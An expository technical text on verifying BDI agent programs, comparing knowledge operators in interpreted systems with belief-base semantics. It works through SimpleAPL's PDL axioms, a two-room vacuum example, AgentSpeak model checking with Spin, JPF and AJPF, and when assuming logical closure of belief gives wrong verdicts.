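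The extra computation that the knowledge operator requires is harder to assess. Lomuscio and colleagues report that, for compactly described models, checking formulas about time and knowledge is PSPACE-complete. Checking formulas of the temporal logic CTL alone is in the same complexity class, so adding knowledge does not raise the worst-case complexity. They also used MCMAS to check an anonymity protocol, which took one second with 10 participants and 49 minutes with 18 participants and about 15 million reachable states. Two problems in the same complexity class can still differ greatly in practice, as the timings for MCK showed, so a verifier who only needs to know what a variable contains has good reason to avoid the knowledge operator.

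### Tautologies and knowledge about knowledge

Alechina and Logan also object that, under the definition, the agent knows many formulas that correspond to nothing in its state. For example, it knows the tautology ¬(paidᵢ ∧ ¬paidᵢ), and it knows that it knows that it knows *paidᵢ*, and so on to any depth.

On the external reading, the repetitions are harmless. Suppose Kᵢφ is true in a state s. Then φ is true in every state that looks the same as s to agent i. If s′ is one of those states, the states that look like s′ to the agent are exactly those that look like s, so Kᵢφ is true in s′ too. Since this holds for every such s′, KᵢKᵢφ is true in s. A formula with four Ks in a row therefore means the same as one with a single K, and it does not imply that the agent reflects on its own knowledge.

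Raimondi accepts that this is a very strong notion of knowledge but considers it appropriate for some purposes, including security. The anonymity protocol that Lomuscio and colleagues checked is a good example. David Chaum devised it as a story in which either one of three cryptographers or the US National Security Agency has paid for the cryptographers' dinner. They want to know whether the agency paid, without exposing a colleague who did. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he can see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, one of the three paid.

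Suppose Cryptographer 1 did not pay, sees two heads and announces "same". Cryptographer 2 also announces "same", but Cryptographer 3 announces "different". One of the other two must have paid. If the coin between them shows heads, Cryptographer 3 lied and is the payer. If it shows tails, both see one head and one tail, so Cryptographer 2 lied and is the payer. Cryptographer 1 has the same local state in both cases and so does not know who paid.

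In the dining cryptographers protocol, a verifier wants knowledge to include every consequence of what the cryptographer has seen, because the protocol must guarantee that the cryptographer cannot work out the payer's name. If "knows" meant "has stored the formula", a program that recorded all three coins and all three announcements would pass the anonymity test as long as it never wrote down the name. Alechina and Logan's objection therefore succeeds when K describes the formulas that a program's rules can find in memory, but not when K measures information.

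### Knowing the next state

Their most striking example concerns the future. Consider a heating controller whose only variable is a timer, in a system with two global states:

- s₀: the timer reads 0 and the valve is closed
- s₁: the timer reads 1 and the valve is open

The system always moves from s₀ to s₁ and stays there. Let q mean that the valve is open, and let Xq mean that q will be true in the next state. Since q is true in s₁, Xq is true in s₀. The controller knows Xq in s₀ because s₀ is the only state in which the timer reads 0. It knows everything else about the next state for the same reason.

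Alechina and Logan deny that this ascription is grounded. They say the agent need not know what comes next, even if the system is entirely deterministic. The controller in this example has no variable for the future, and another component may operate the valve.

On the external reading, the ascription is correct because a timer reading of 0 guarantees that the valve is about to open. A designer could use this guarantee to start a pump one step early. If we add a third possible state, s₂, in which the timer reads 0 and the valve is permanently jammed shut, the controller no longer knows Xq in s₀, although its code and memory are unchanged. Whether it knows Xq therefore depends on the whole system, not just on the contents of its memory. This part of the objection still holds, since explaining the controller's behaviour by its beliefs requires knowing which values its rules test, and K does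 not identify those values.

Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "grounded". Lomuscio and colleagues call a semantics grounded if it defines every operator in terms of the system's computational states, as interpreted systems do. Alechina and Logan want each belief to correspond to a configuration of the agent's own memory, which interpreted systems do not provide. The word is still used for both approaches, and *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) applies it to a logic built on stored belief bases.

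Defenders of interpreted systems have their own objection to rival tools that translate agent programs for the model checker SPIN. According to *Verification of multiagent systems via ordered binary decision diagrams*, these tools reduce the agents' attitudes to predicates, so they verify only how those predicates change over time. Alechina and Logan would accept this description, since they think treating beliefs this way is inevitable when verifying real agent programs.

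### From memory locations to beliefs

Their own proposal starts with the agent's memory, which they divide into locations that each hold one of finitely many values. The verifier fixes a mapping Aᵢ from states to finite sets of literals, which translates the values in agent i's memory into statements about the world. The rule for belief is then:

Bᵢp is true in state s if and only if p is a member of Aᵢ(s).

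For example, one location might hold the output of a temperature sensor, an integer between −50 and 50. The mapping can translate the value 20 into the belief that the temperature outside is 20°C. It can also be coarser and translate every value above 20 into the belief that it is warm. If the sensor fails and leaves the location empty, the agent may have no belief about the temperature.

The translation does not depend on the weather, so if the sensor sticks at 20 on a freezing day, the agent falsely believes it is 20°C outside. The operator K cannot describe this mistake, because an agent can know only what is true. An agent with two sensors may even hold contradictory beliefs.

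Technically, Alechina and Logan use the older approach of listing the formulas that an agent believes in each state. The older version allowed any list, but they require the values in the agent's memory to determine it. They handle goals in the same way.

The mapping also works for reactive programs, which respond directly to their surroundings and store no beliefs. It is still useful to describe these programs as having beliefs. Suppose a robot's left-hand sensor writes a distance in centimetres to memory, and the robot turns right if the number is below 30. A verifier can translate every number below 30 into the belief that there is an obstacle to the left. The robot then satisfies the requirement that it turns right whenever it has this belief.

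Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005) had earlier taken a position between the two camps in *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents*. In their logic, an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions depend on its observations, meaning its local states, and they check formulas with techniques based on interpreted systems. This ties all three attitudes to the program's state, but it does not remove logical omniscience as long as believing a formula means that it is true throughout some set of possibilities. Avoiding omniscience requires changing that definition, as Alechina and Logan do.

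### Who validates the mapping?

Suppose another verifier translates every distance below 50 centimetres into the belief that there is an obstacle. At 40 centimetres the robot then has the belief but drives straight on, so the same program now violates the requirement. Alechina and Logan assume that the verifier has a suitable mapping and give no procedure for testing it.

Interpreted systems also depend on the verifier's judgement, because the verifier has to specify the global states in which there is an obstacle to the left. But this is a claim about the world, which the verifier can check by measuring. Using a mapping requires a further claim about what a number in memory represents in the program.

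A verifier can partly check this claim with a tool from the other camp. Raimondi and Lomuscio divide each agent's local states into correct and faulty ones, and define an operator for what one agent knows assuming another is working correctly. The verifier could treat the sensor as a separate agent and require that, whenever the mapping ascribes a belief, the program knows it to be true assuming the sensor works. Translating 20 as "it is 20°C outside" passes this test if the working sensor is accurate, while translating it as "it is raining" fails. But the test cannot determine whether 30 or 50 centimetres is right if working sensors measure both distances accurately and "obstacle" has no agreed definition.

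The program's behaviour is another kind of evidence for the beliefs ascribed to it. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) use an interpretation map to assign each state of a system a probability distribution, which represents the system's beliefs about the world. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot directly observe the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo count a system as solving one if some interpretation map describes its beliefs about the hidden state and its actions are optimal given those beliefs.

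This test rules out some mappings, but its result depends on the goal. Driving on at 40 centimetres may be optimal for a robot that is supposed to save time and a mistake for one that must never touch anything. Biehl and Virgo therefore define an agent as a system together with an interpretation. Requiring optimal action is also a problem for verifiers, because they are looking for programs that act badly. If a bug makes the robot ignore obstacles, the intended interpretation will fail the test, and another interpretation, in which ignoring obstacles serves a different goal, may pass.

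The people who specify the robot should therefore choose the mapping, with advice from whoever knows the sensors, and finalize it before verification begins. Otherwise a verifier can make a failed requirement pass by changing the threshold.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives behaviour a larger role. When we take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, the only way to confirm that it has the beliefs is to test such predictions. This doesn't require access to memory, so we could apply the method to a reactive robot or to a program whose code is secret.

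Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, argues that this method ascribes too many beliefs to any agent with limited powers of reasoning. For example, a perfectly rational student who wants to give true answers in a first-year logic exam ought to do very well, but few students get full marks. Jago proposes that we never ascribe a belief that the agent could not assent to, given its cognitive limitations.

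The objection is more serious for Dennett's account than for the external definition of knowledge. Moses does not claim that a program will act on everything it knows. Dennett, however, uses beliefs to predict actions, so ascribing too many beliefs to a program leads to false predictions.

Dennett's answer is to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. Jago looks for a systematic way to do this and finds none that works. One candidate, from Hintikka, limits an agent's logical ability by how many quantifiers ("every", "some") are nested inside one another in a sentence. But sentences without quantifiers always fall within this limit, so the agent still believes every propositional tautology, however long. The limit is also the same for all subjects, whereas a mathematician may prove a hard theorem and then struggle with an apparently simpler corollary.

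Another candidate removes the beliefs that need the longest chains of justification. It also assumes that ability is uniform, and it requires us to know how the agent reached each belief. For example, an agent that believes φ, ψ and φ → ψ may have inferred ψ from the other two, or φ → ψ from ψ.

Jago therefore starts with a small set of beliefs and adds to it. The initial set contains the beliefs that the agent's actions and stated opinions reveal, along with the plain facts it has learned directly from experience. We then let the agent draw inferences one at a time, up to a limit δ, which we set just high enough to explain its behaviour. For an artificial agent, Jago suggests using the system's actual inference rules. Alechina and Logan's mapping could supply the initial beliefs.

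Even this method can ascribe too much. Suppose a program starts with p, p → q and p → r, its only inference rule is modus ponens, and δ is 1. In one step it can infer q or r, but not both. Jago counts as a belief anything that some sequence of δ steps would produce, so the method ascribes both q and r to the program. To find out which of them it has inferred, a verifier must follow the steps the program takes.

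## How are programs verified from the contents of their belief bases?

When an agent program only looks up stored facts and acts on them, a verifier can treat the contents of the program's belief base as its beliefs and track how each action changes them. The programming language already marks part of the program's memory as beliefs, so the verifier doesn't need a set of possible worlds or a separate mapping from memory to beliefs.

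In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues work this out in full for SimpleAPL, the language of the breakfast agent, using the two-room vacuum cleaner mentioned earlier as their example. Other researchers have model-checked programs in AgentSpeak, a similar language, against requirements about what each agent believes, wants and intends.

### The state of a SimpleAPL program

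A configuration of a SimpleAPL program is a triple ⟨σ, γ, Π⟩:

- σ is the belief base, a finite set of atomic sentences
- γ is the set of goals, each of which is an atomic sentence or the negation of one
- Π is the set of plans that the program is currently carrying out

The vacuum cleaner starts with the beliefs *room1* (it is in room 1) and *battery* (its battery is charged), the goals *clean1* and *clean2*, and no plans.

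The belief base contains no negations, but rules and plans can still test for them, because SimpleAPL makes the closed-world assumption. It answers queries as follows, with −p for "not p":

- p succeeds if and only if p is in σ
- −p succeeds if and only if p is not in σ
- "φ and ψ" succeeds if and only if both parts succeed
- "φ or ψ" succeeds if and only if at least one part succeeds

At the start, the query −*clean2* succeeds, although the belief base contains nothing about the state of room 2. A SimpleAPL program cannot distinguish a room it believes is dirty from a room it has no information about.

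Actions change the belief base. An action can have several preconditions, each with its own effect, but no two of them can hold at once. The vacuum cleaner has four actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect on the belief base |
|---|---|---|
| moveR | *room1* | adds *room2*, removes *room1* |
| moveL | *room2* | adds *room1*, removes *room2* |
| suck | *room1* and *battery* | adds *clean1*, removes *battery* |
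| suck | *room2* and *battery* | adds *clean2*, removes *battery* |
| charge | −*battery* | adds *battery* |

After each action, the program drops any goal it believes it has achieved. For simplicity, Alechina and colleagues assume that actions always succeed and that the agent's beliefs are always correct. If a real vacuum cleaner's hose were blocked, their proofs would still show that it believes the rooms are clean, but wouldn't show that the rooms are actually clean.

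### A belief operator for atoms only

The truth condition for belief is the belief-base rule given earlier, restricted to atomic sentences. In a state with belief base σ:

Bp is true if and only if p is in σ.

The language has no formulas such as B(p ∨ q) or B¬p, so a verifier cannot even write down the principle that Bp and B(p → q) imply Bq. To represent a compound query, the verifier breaks it up and applies B to each atom separately:

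| Query in the program | Formula in the logic |
|---|---|
| p | Bp |
| −p | ¬Bp |
| p and q | Bp ∧ Bq |
| p or −q | Bp ∨ ¬Bq |

Alechina and colleagues prove that, under the translation, a query succeeds in a configuration if and only if its formula is true in the corresponding state.

The successful queries are closed under logical consequence, even though this approach seems to avoid logical omniscience. The query "p or −p" always succeeds, and if p and "−p or q" both succeed, so does q. In general, a query succeeds exactly when it is true in the one world where the atoms in σ are true and all others are false. If we said that the program believes every formula that succeeds as a query, its beliefs would be closed in the same way, as in a possible-worlds model with a single world.

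In this case, assuming closure does not overestimate what the program can do. Evaluating a query takes one lookup for each atom in it, however many consequences the belief base has. The delivery robot described earlier had to combine stored conditionals such as p → q to reach r, but SimpleAPL cannot store conditionals. The full languages it simplifies, 3APL and 2APL, store rules of the form "if p and q, then r", so answering a query in them can require inference.

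### Translating the program

To reason about what the agent will believe later, Alechina and colleagues use propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a logic for describing the results of programs. It has two operators for a program ρ:

- [ρ]φ means that φ is true at the end of every completed run of ρ
- ⟨ρ⟩φ means that φ is true at the end of at least one completed run of ρ

PDL builds programs from basic actions. The program ρ₁; ρ₂ does ρ₁ and then ρ₂, while ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂ does one or the other. The test φ? continues if φ is true and blocks otherwise. ρ* repeats ρ any finite number of times, including none, and ρ⁺ repeats it at least once.

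The vacuum cleaner has three rules:

1. If it has the goal *clean1* and its battery is charged, it sucks if it is in room 1. Otherwise it moves left and then sucks.
2. If it has the goal *clean2* and its battery is charged, it sucks if it is in room 2. Otherwise it moves right and then sucks.
3. If its battery is flat, it charges if it is in room 2. Otherwise it moves right and then charges.

In PDL, the first rule becomes:

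(G(clean1) ∧ B(battery))?; ((B(room1)?; suck) ∪ (¬B(room1)?; moveL; suck))

The opening test checks whether the rule applies, and the rest is the rule's plan. An "if" statement becomes a choice between two branches with opposite tests, so only one can run. The loop "while φ do π" becomes (φ?; π)*; ¬φ?, which repeats π as long as the test for φ succeeds and stops when it fails.

Let *vac* be the choice between the three translated rules. One run of *vac* picks an applicable rule and carries out its plan to the end. Alechina and colleagues call this strategy non-interleaved execution, because the agent finishes each plan before starting another. The program vac³ runs *vac* three times in a row.

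### Five axioms and two theorems

The logic consists of ordinary propositional logic, the standard axioms of PDL and five further axiom schemes. In these schemes, pre and post stand for the translated precondition and effect of an action α. The formula ⊤ is always true, so ⟨α⟩⊤ means that the agent can perform α.

- **A1:** Bp → ¬Gp. The agent does not pursue what it already believes.
- **A2:** G(−p) → Bp. The agent pursues the falsehood of p only if it believes p.
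- **A3:** (pre ∧ Φ) → [α](post ∧ Φ). If a precondition of α holds, its effect holds after α, and everything the effect does not mention stays as it was.
- **A4:** (¬pre₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬preₖ) → ¬⟨α⟩⊤. If none of α's preconditions holds, the agent cannot perform α.
- **A5:** pre → ⟨α⟩⊤. If a precondition of α holds, the agent can perform α.

A verifier does not have to check A1, the example rule from earlier, for each SimpleAPL program, because the language drops achieved goals automatically.

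In A3, Φ is any statement about beliefs and goals that shares no atoms with the effect of the action. Suppose the agent is in room 1 with a charged battery and wants to clean room 2. Sucking affects *clean1* and *battery*, so Φ can include both the agent's location and its other goal:

(B(room1) ∧ B(battery) ∧ G(clean2)) → [suck](B(clean1) ∧ ¬B(battery) ∧ B(room1) ∧ G(clean2))

Φ must not contain statements about what the agent can do. For example, "the agent can suck" mentions no atoms, but it is true before this action and false afterwards because the action leaves the battery flat.

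Alechina and colleagues prove that the axioms are sound and complete. Soundness means that every formula that can be derived from the axioms is true in all models that fit the program's actions. Completeness means that every formula true in all those models can be derived.

A second theorem connects the models to the running program. If the program and the model start with the same beliefs and goals, the program can reach a configuration with belief base σ′, goals γ′ and no unfinished plans if and only if the translated program has a path in the model to a state with the same σ′ and γ′. Wooldridge found this precise relationship between logic and computation missing from most theories of agents. By this theorem, a proof about vac³ applies to three cycles of the SimpleAPL program, provided that its interpreter follows the published definition of the language.

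### Cleaning two rooms in three cycles

At the start, the vacuum cleaner has a charged battery and both goals, so rules 1 and 2 apply, and it can clean either room first. The table shows its actions and its belief base after each cycle.

| Cycle | Room 1 first | Room 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *room1, battery* | *room1, battery* |
| 1 | suck: *room1, clean1* | moveR, suck: *room2, clean2* |
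| 2 | moveR, charge: *room2, battery, clean1* | charge: *room2, battery, clean2* |
| 3 | suck: *room2, clean1, clean2* | moveL, suck: *room1, clean1, clean2* |

The agent has a choice only in the first cycle. In the second, the battery is flat, so only rule 3 applies. By the third, the agent has dropped the goal it achieved in the first, so only the rule for the other room applies. Both possible runs end with both rooms clean. The agent needs all three cycles because cleaning each room uses a full battery and it has to recharge in between.

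Alechina and colleagues proved two formulas about this program. Let *init* stand for the starting conditions G(clean1) ∧ G(clean2) ∧ B(battery) ∧ B(room1):

init → ⟨vac³⟩(B(clean1) ∧ B(clean2))

init → [vac³](B(clean1) ∧ B(clean2))

They call the first formula a liveness property and the second a safety property. The first requires only that some run succeeds, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will clean both rooms. The second covers all completed runs, but it would also be true if there were none. After the third cycle, the agent recharges once more and then has a full battery and no goals, so no rule applies and there are no runs of vac⁵. This makes [vac⁵]φ true for every φ, including the claim that both rooms are dirty. A verifier therefore also needs the first formula to show that the program can complete three cycles.

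The theorem prover MSPASS, which accepts PDL formulas without the repetition operator, verified the first formula almost instantly. Alechina and colleagues supplied only four instances of A3 for this proof, one for each action on the route that starts with room 1, because ⟨vac³⟩ requires only one successful route. A proof of [vac³] must cover both routes.

They also proved a property called blind commitment, that the agent never gives up a goal until it believes it has achieved it:

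G(clean1) → [vac⁺](B(clean1) ∨ G(clean1))

This formula covers any number of cycles, so tracing individual runs is no longer enough. MSPASS first proved that if the agent believes room 1 is clean or has the goal of cleaning it, at least one of these is also true after one more cycle. PDL-TABLEAU, a prover that can handle repetition, then proved the full property.

### Sixty-four cases for every action

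Alechina and colleagues wrote these encodings by hand and chose the instances of A3 that each proof needed. A tool that generated the encodings automatically would lack information about which facts matter later in the proof. The naive solution is to let Φ range over every complete description of what the action leaves unchanged.

According to the agent's belief base, the agent is in one of two rooms, each room is clean or not, and the battery is charged or flat, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 belief states. Each of the two goals may be present or absent, so there are 16 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the naive encoding requires 64 instances of A3 for every action. The number of instances doubles with each additional independent belief or goal.

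A1 rules out some of these combinations, because the agent cannot both believe a room is clean and have the goal of cleaning it. Each room then has three possibilities (the belief, the goal, or neither), which leaves 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The number still grows exponentially, and Alechina and colleagues observe that the naive method more or less turns theorem proving into model checking, because the axioms list every entry in the program's transition table. They suggest reducing the number of instances by removing parts of the program irrelevant to the property, or by using more compact axioms for what an action leaves unchanged.

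### What happens in the middle of a plan

The correspondence theorem applies to configurations in which the agent has no unfinished plans. A formula that begins with [vac⁺] therefore describes the agent's beliefs between plans, and it can be true even if the agent violates a requirement in the middle of a plan.

Suppose the designer wants the vacuum cleaner never to be in room 2 with a flat battery while that room is dirty. From the normal starting state, this requirement holds at the end of every plan. But if the agent cleans room 1 first, its next plan is to move right and then charge. Between those two actions, it is in room 2 with a flat battery, and the room is still dirty. To catch this violation, the verifier also has to write formulas about the unfinished plan.

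The strategy for choosing plans also matters. Under interleaved execution, the agent can start new plans before finishing old ones and switch between them after every step. It can then respond to an urgent task during a long one, but Alechina and colleagues warn that the plans may interfere with each other. In the vacuum cleaner, they can do so as follows:

1. The agent adopts the plans for both rooms.
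2. The first plan checks that the agent is in room 1, which leaves only the action suck.
3. The second plan checks that the agent is not in room 2 and moves it there.
4. The agent returns to the first plan and sucks, which cleans room 2 and empties the battery.
5. It adopts the charging plan and recharges.
6. It finishes the second plan by sucking in room 2 again.

The agent has completed three plans, but room 1 is still dirty. Therefore, even with the same rules, actions and starting beliefs, the guarantee for three cycles holds only if the agent does not interleave its plans.

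Alechina and colleagues prove a second correspondence theorem for interleaved execution, using a version of PDL with an operator for mixing the steps of two programs. Existing PDL provers did not accept this operator. A verifier can rewrite any formula without it, but the new formula's length may be doubly exponential in the length of the original.

### Model checking AgentSpeak

Designers of practical BDI systems had long represented beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures instead of modal operators. Rao attributed this to the complexity of proving theorems or checking models in the BDI logics. He introduced AgentSpeak(L), the original version of AgentSpeak, to bring theory closer to these systems.

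An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body of actions and further goals. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translate such agents for two existing model checkers, Spin and Java PathFinder (JPF). Spin has its own modelling language, while JPF explores the possible executions of a Java program.

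Model checking in this form requires a finite number of states. For Spin, the user must set limits in advance, such as how many beliefs an agent can hold and how many messages can be waiting for it. If an agent exceeds a limit during the check, Spin reports an error and stops rather than giving a verdict on a system with missing beliefs.

The translation also replaces each attitude in the specification with a check on the agent's data:

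- An agent believes φ if φ is in its belief base. By the closed-world assumption, it believes ¬φ if φ is absent.
- It intends φ if φ is the goal of a plan that it has started, including plans that it has suspended.
- It desires φ if it intends φ or has just received φ as a goal and not yet chosen a plan.

As in SimpleAPL, these operators apply only to atomic formulas. The rest is a formula of linear temporal logic (with operators such as "always" and "eventually"), which Spin can check without special support for belief.

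### Two robots and an outdated belief

Bordini and colleagues tested their tools on two robots that clear garbage from a 5 × 5 grid. Robot r1 searches the grid, carries any garbage it finds to r2, drops it there and returns to continue the search. Robot r2 burns the garbage. In the model, the garbage is scattered at random, and r1's arm may fail twice before it picks up a piece.

Model checking exposed mistakes in earlier versions of r1's program. In one, a missing condition made r1 react to garbage that it happened to pass while it was already delivering another piece. The designers then checked six requirements on the corrected program. Five held, but this one failed:

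always (r1 believes there is garbage where it is → eventually there is garbage where r2 is)

The requirement can be false even though r1 takes everything it finds to r2. Suppose r1 drops the last piece of garbage beside r2, and r2 burns it at once. r1's belief base still contains the formula for garbage at r1's position until r1 next updates its beliefs. The requirement is false until then, because no garbage is left anywhere and none will ever appear at r2's position again.

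If the designers had written "knows" instead of "believes", this case would not have counted against the requirement, because under the external notion of knowledge r1 cannot know that there is garbage beside it once r2 has burned the last piece. The case still matters to the designers because r1's rules respond to the stored formula whether or not it is true.

Another of the six requirements is that at some point r1 intends to continue checking and believes that it is checking the grid. Spin took about 66 seconds to verify this, and JPF took almost 19 hours. With the garbage at two fixed positions, the times fell to about 5 seconds for Spin and 77 seconds for JPF, so most of the original time went to covering the many places where the garbage might be.

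### One checker for several languages

A translator for AgentSpeak can't be used for programs in other BDI languages. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a more general tool called AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder (*Model checking agent programming languages*, 2011). Developers can use the tool's library of Java components for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions to write an interpreter for a BDI language. AJPF can then model-check any program that runs on such an interpreter, using the same specification language across BDI languages. The team took about a week to write and debug an interpreter for the language SAAPL and two weeks for GOAL.

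In AJPF, B(a, f) is true when f follows from the state of agent a according to the consequence check that a's language uses. For one language, this check may search for f in the belief base. The library's default check can also apply stored rules of the form "if p and q, then r", so an agent may believe formulas that it does not store.

Letting each language use its own check for belief keeps the belief operator close to each program, but the same formula can then mean different things for two agents in one system. Dennis and colleagues verified a system in which agents written in three languages worked together. If two agents written in different languages both store p and "if p, then q", B(a, q) may be true for the agent whose language applies rules and false for the one whose language only looks up facts. The verifier has to know which check each language uses to interpret a verification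 result.

Dennis and colleagues also rewrote the garbage robots in Gwendolen, one of the languages AJPF supports, and checked the same requirement again.

| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| JPF with the AgentSpeak translator | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored a tenth as many states as the earlier JPF version and took about half as long. Part of the improvement may come from JPF itself, which other developers had since made faster. Spin was still much faster, processing about 5,000 states a second, while AJPF spent more than a second on each state because every step of an agent executes many low-level Java instructions.

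In tests with auctions and with a manager that assigns tasks to other agents, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents. Small systems are manageable. With three agents bidding for one task, AJPF needed 152 states to verify that the manager eventually believes the task is done.

AJPF saves time by checking requirements only at the end of each reasoning cycle, in which an agent typically perceives, selects a plan and carries out a step. It therefore misses any belief that the agent adds and deletes within one cycle. As with the vacuum cleaner's unfinished plans, a result that a requirement "always" holds covers only the points at which AJPF checked it.

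The verification results also depend on how faithfully each interpreter implements its language. Alechina and colleagues proved that their logic matches the definition of SimpleAPL. Dennis and colleagues used a version of GOAL that differs slightly from the published one. They had not proved the two versions equivalent, but they expected such a proof to be feasible.

### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

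None of these specification languages can express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. AgentSpeak programs can come close by recording where each belief came from. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, attach a list of sources to every stored formula. The entry b[percept] means that the agent perceived b, b[self] means that it added b as a note to itself, and b[ag2] means that agent 2 told it b.

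A plan can require particular sources. If its condition is that two named witnesses have reported cheating, a report from only one of them does not satisfy it. Formally, a query succeeds if some stored formula matches it and has at least the sources the query specifies. The agent does not otherwise combine stored formulas.

Vieira and colleagues use this to define a shared belief. Agents 1 and 2 share b when each stores b with both itself (b[self]) and the other agent as sources. Both agents have the same three plans. An agent with the goal of sharing b first adds b to its own belief base, then sends b to the other agent and asks it to do the same. Once it has b from both sources, it stops.

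A proof by hand, which follows the rules of the language one at a time, shows that these plans can lead to a shared belief. It assumes that messages arrive, that the second agent accepts the request, and that every event and intention is eventually selected. It does not show that the agents will succeed in every run, because another plan might delete b before they finish.

A shared belief in this sense requires only four stored entries, but it is much weaker than common knowledge. The entry b[ag2] shows that agent 2 sent b, but agent 2 may have lied or since deleted b. The entry is still the right thing to verify for a program whose rules test only whether a message has arrived.

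### Nine principles of rational agency

A verifier may also want to know whether a programming language rules out irrational combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff proposed nine principles based on the "asymmetry thesis" of the philosopher Michael Bratman. According to this thesis, it is irrational to intend to do something you believe you will not do, but you can rationally intend to do something without being sure that you will. As da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi explain, Rao and Georgeff took the same view of goals. A rational agent's goals should be consistent with its beliefs, but the agent need not believe that it will achieve them.

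In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, Bordini and Moreira (2004) examined which of the nine principles AgentSpeak(L) satisfies. To make the question precise, they first defined belief, desire and intention in terms of the agent's configuration. Bordini and colleagues later used the same definitions for model checking.

An AgentSpeak agent can intend something without believing it. Robot r1, for example, intends to take garbage to r2 but has no formula in its belief base representing that it has done so. An agent can also believe something it does not intend, as when r1 believes that r2 is at a certain position, which is not one of r1's goals. An agent can desire something that it does not yet intend if it has received a goal but has not chosen a plan. It cannot intend something without desiring it, because every intention is by definition a desire.

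Consistency between intentions and beliefs is harder to obtain. Written as a formula, it requires that an agent intending φ does not believe ¬φ. But under the closed-world assumption, an agent believes ¬φ whenever φ is absent from its belief base. For example, robot r1 intends to take the garbage to r2, but the formula for this goal is not in its belief base, so r1 believes the negation. Nearly every agent with an unachieved goal violates the consistency formula in this way.

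This does not show that r1 is irrational. It believes that it has not delivered the garbage yet, which is a good reason to intend to deliver it. Bratman's thesis concerns the belief that one will never do what one intends. The belief operator applies only to atomic formulas about the present, so it cannot express the difference between these two beliefs. A verifier who copied the thesis from a richer BDI logic would therefore wrongly conclude that r1 is irrational.

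AgentSpeak also lacks an equivalent of A1. Suppose an agent stores p, and one of its plans sets p as a goal. If the agent has an unconditional plan for achieving p, it will adopt that plan and intend what it already believes. SimpleAPL makes this impossible for every program, but in AgentSpeak the verifier has to check each program for it.

Defining intentions as stored goals avoids one difficulty of the older logics, the side-effect problem. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that it will hurt without intending the pain. If intentions are closed under believed consequences, the patient intends the pain too. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* compares two influential BDI logics. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's logic captures parts of Bratman's asymmetry thesis well but does not solve every version of the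 side-effect problem. Rao and Georgeff's logic solves every version but captures only a weak form of the thesis. The problem does not arise in AgentSpeak, because an agent intends only the goals of plans that it has started. Robot r1 intends to deliver the garbage but not to wear out its wheels, even if its designer has told it that every delivery wears them out.

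## When does assuming closure give a wrong verdict?

Alechina and Logan argue against closed models of belief, but they concede that closure can be harmless. Suppose a program only tests whether it believes p or whether it believes ¬p, for single facts p, and the verifier has ascribed those beliefs correctly. The verifier can then safely ascribe all their logical consequences, because none of the program's choices depend on the extra beliefs.

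Closing a consistent set of literals under logical consequence adds no new literals. If an agent believes *home*, *raining* and ¬*late*, closure adds infinitely many formulas, such as *home* ∨ *late* and ¬¬*raining*. It does not add *hungry*, because all three beliefs can be true while *hungry* is false. The same argument applies to every other literal outside the set. A test for a single literal therefore gives the same result on the agent's belief base as on the closed set.

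A compound test can give one result on the program's stored beliefs and another on their logical closure. Suppose the program stores negative facts explicitly and evaluates "*hungry* or ¬*hungry*" by looking up each part. If neither is stored, the test fails, although the closed set contains every tautology. SimpleAPL avoids this difference through the closed-world assumption, which makes ¬*hungry* true whenever *hungry* is not stored.

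### Beliefs that the program does not have

Even a program that tests only single facts can differ from its closed model if the closed set contains a literal that the program does not store. This can happen when the program has not applied a stored rule. The delivery robot described earlier stores p and p → q, so its closed set contains q, but a test for q fails until the robot applies the rule.

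The verifier can also introduce new literals without noticing. Suppose a robot vacuum looks for its charger room by room and stores *charger_here* only when its camera detects the charger. The verifier knows that the charger is in room 2 and leaves out all worlds where the charger is elsewhere. In this model, a robot that believes it is in room 2 also believes *charger_here*, because *charger_here* is true in every remaining world where the robot is in room 2. The real robot may drive past the charger if the camera misses it. This mistake is harder to find than an unapplied rule because the constraint comes from the verifier's choice of worlds and is not in the program.

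The most drastic case is a contradiction, such as the beliefs *warm* and ¬*warm* in an agent whose two temperature sensors disagree. Any formula q then follows in classical logic:

1. The agent believes *warm*, so its closed set contains *warm* ∨ q.
2. The agent also believes ¬*warm*, which rules out the first half of *warm* ∨ q.
3. The closed set therefore contains q.

Since q was arbitrary, the closed set contains every formula, including "the building is on fire" and "the building is not on fire", a result logicians call the principle of explosion. A possible-worlds model gives the same result because no world makes both *warm* and ¬*warm* true. The set of worlds that the agent considers possible is then empty, and every formula is true throughout an empty set. Many logics of belief exclude this case by requiring the agent to consider at least one world possible. In their comparison of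 ways to avoid logical omniscience, Halpern and Pucella note that an agent in such a logic cannot know inconsistent facts. A verifier who uses such a logic therefore cannot represent the agent with two disagreeing sensors.

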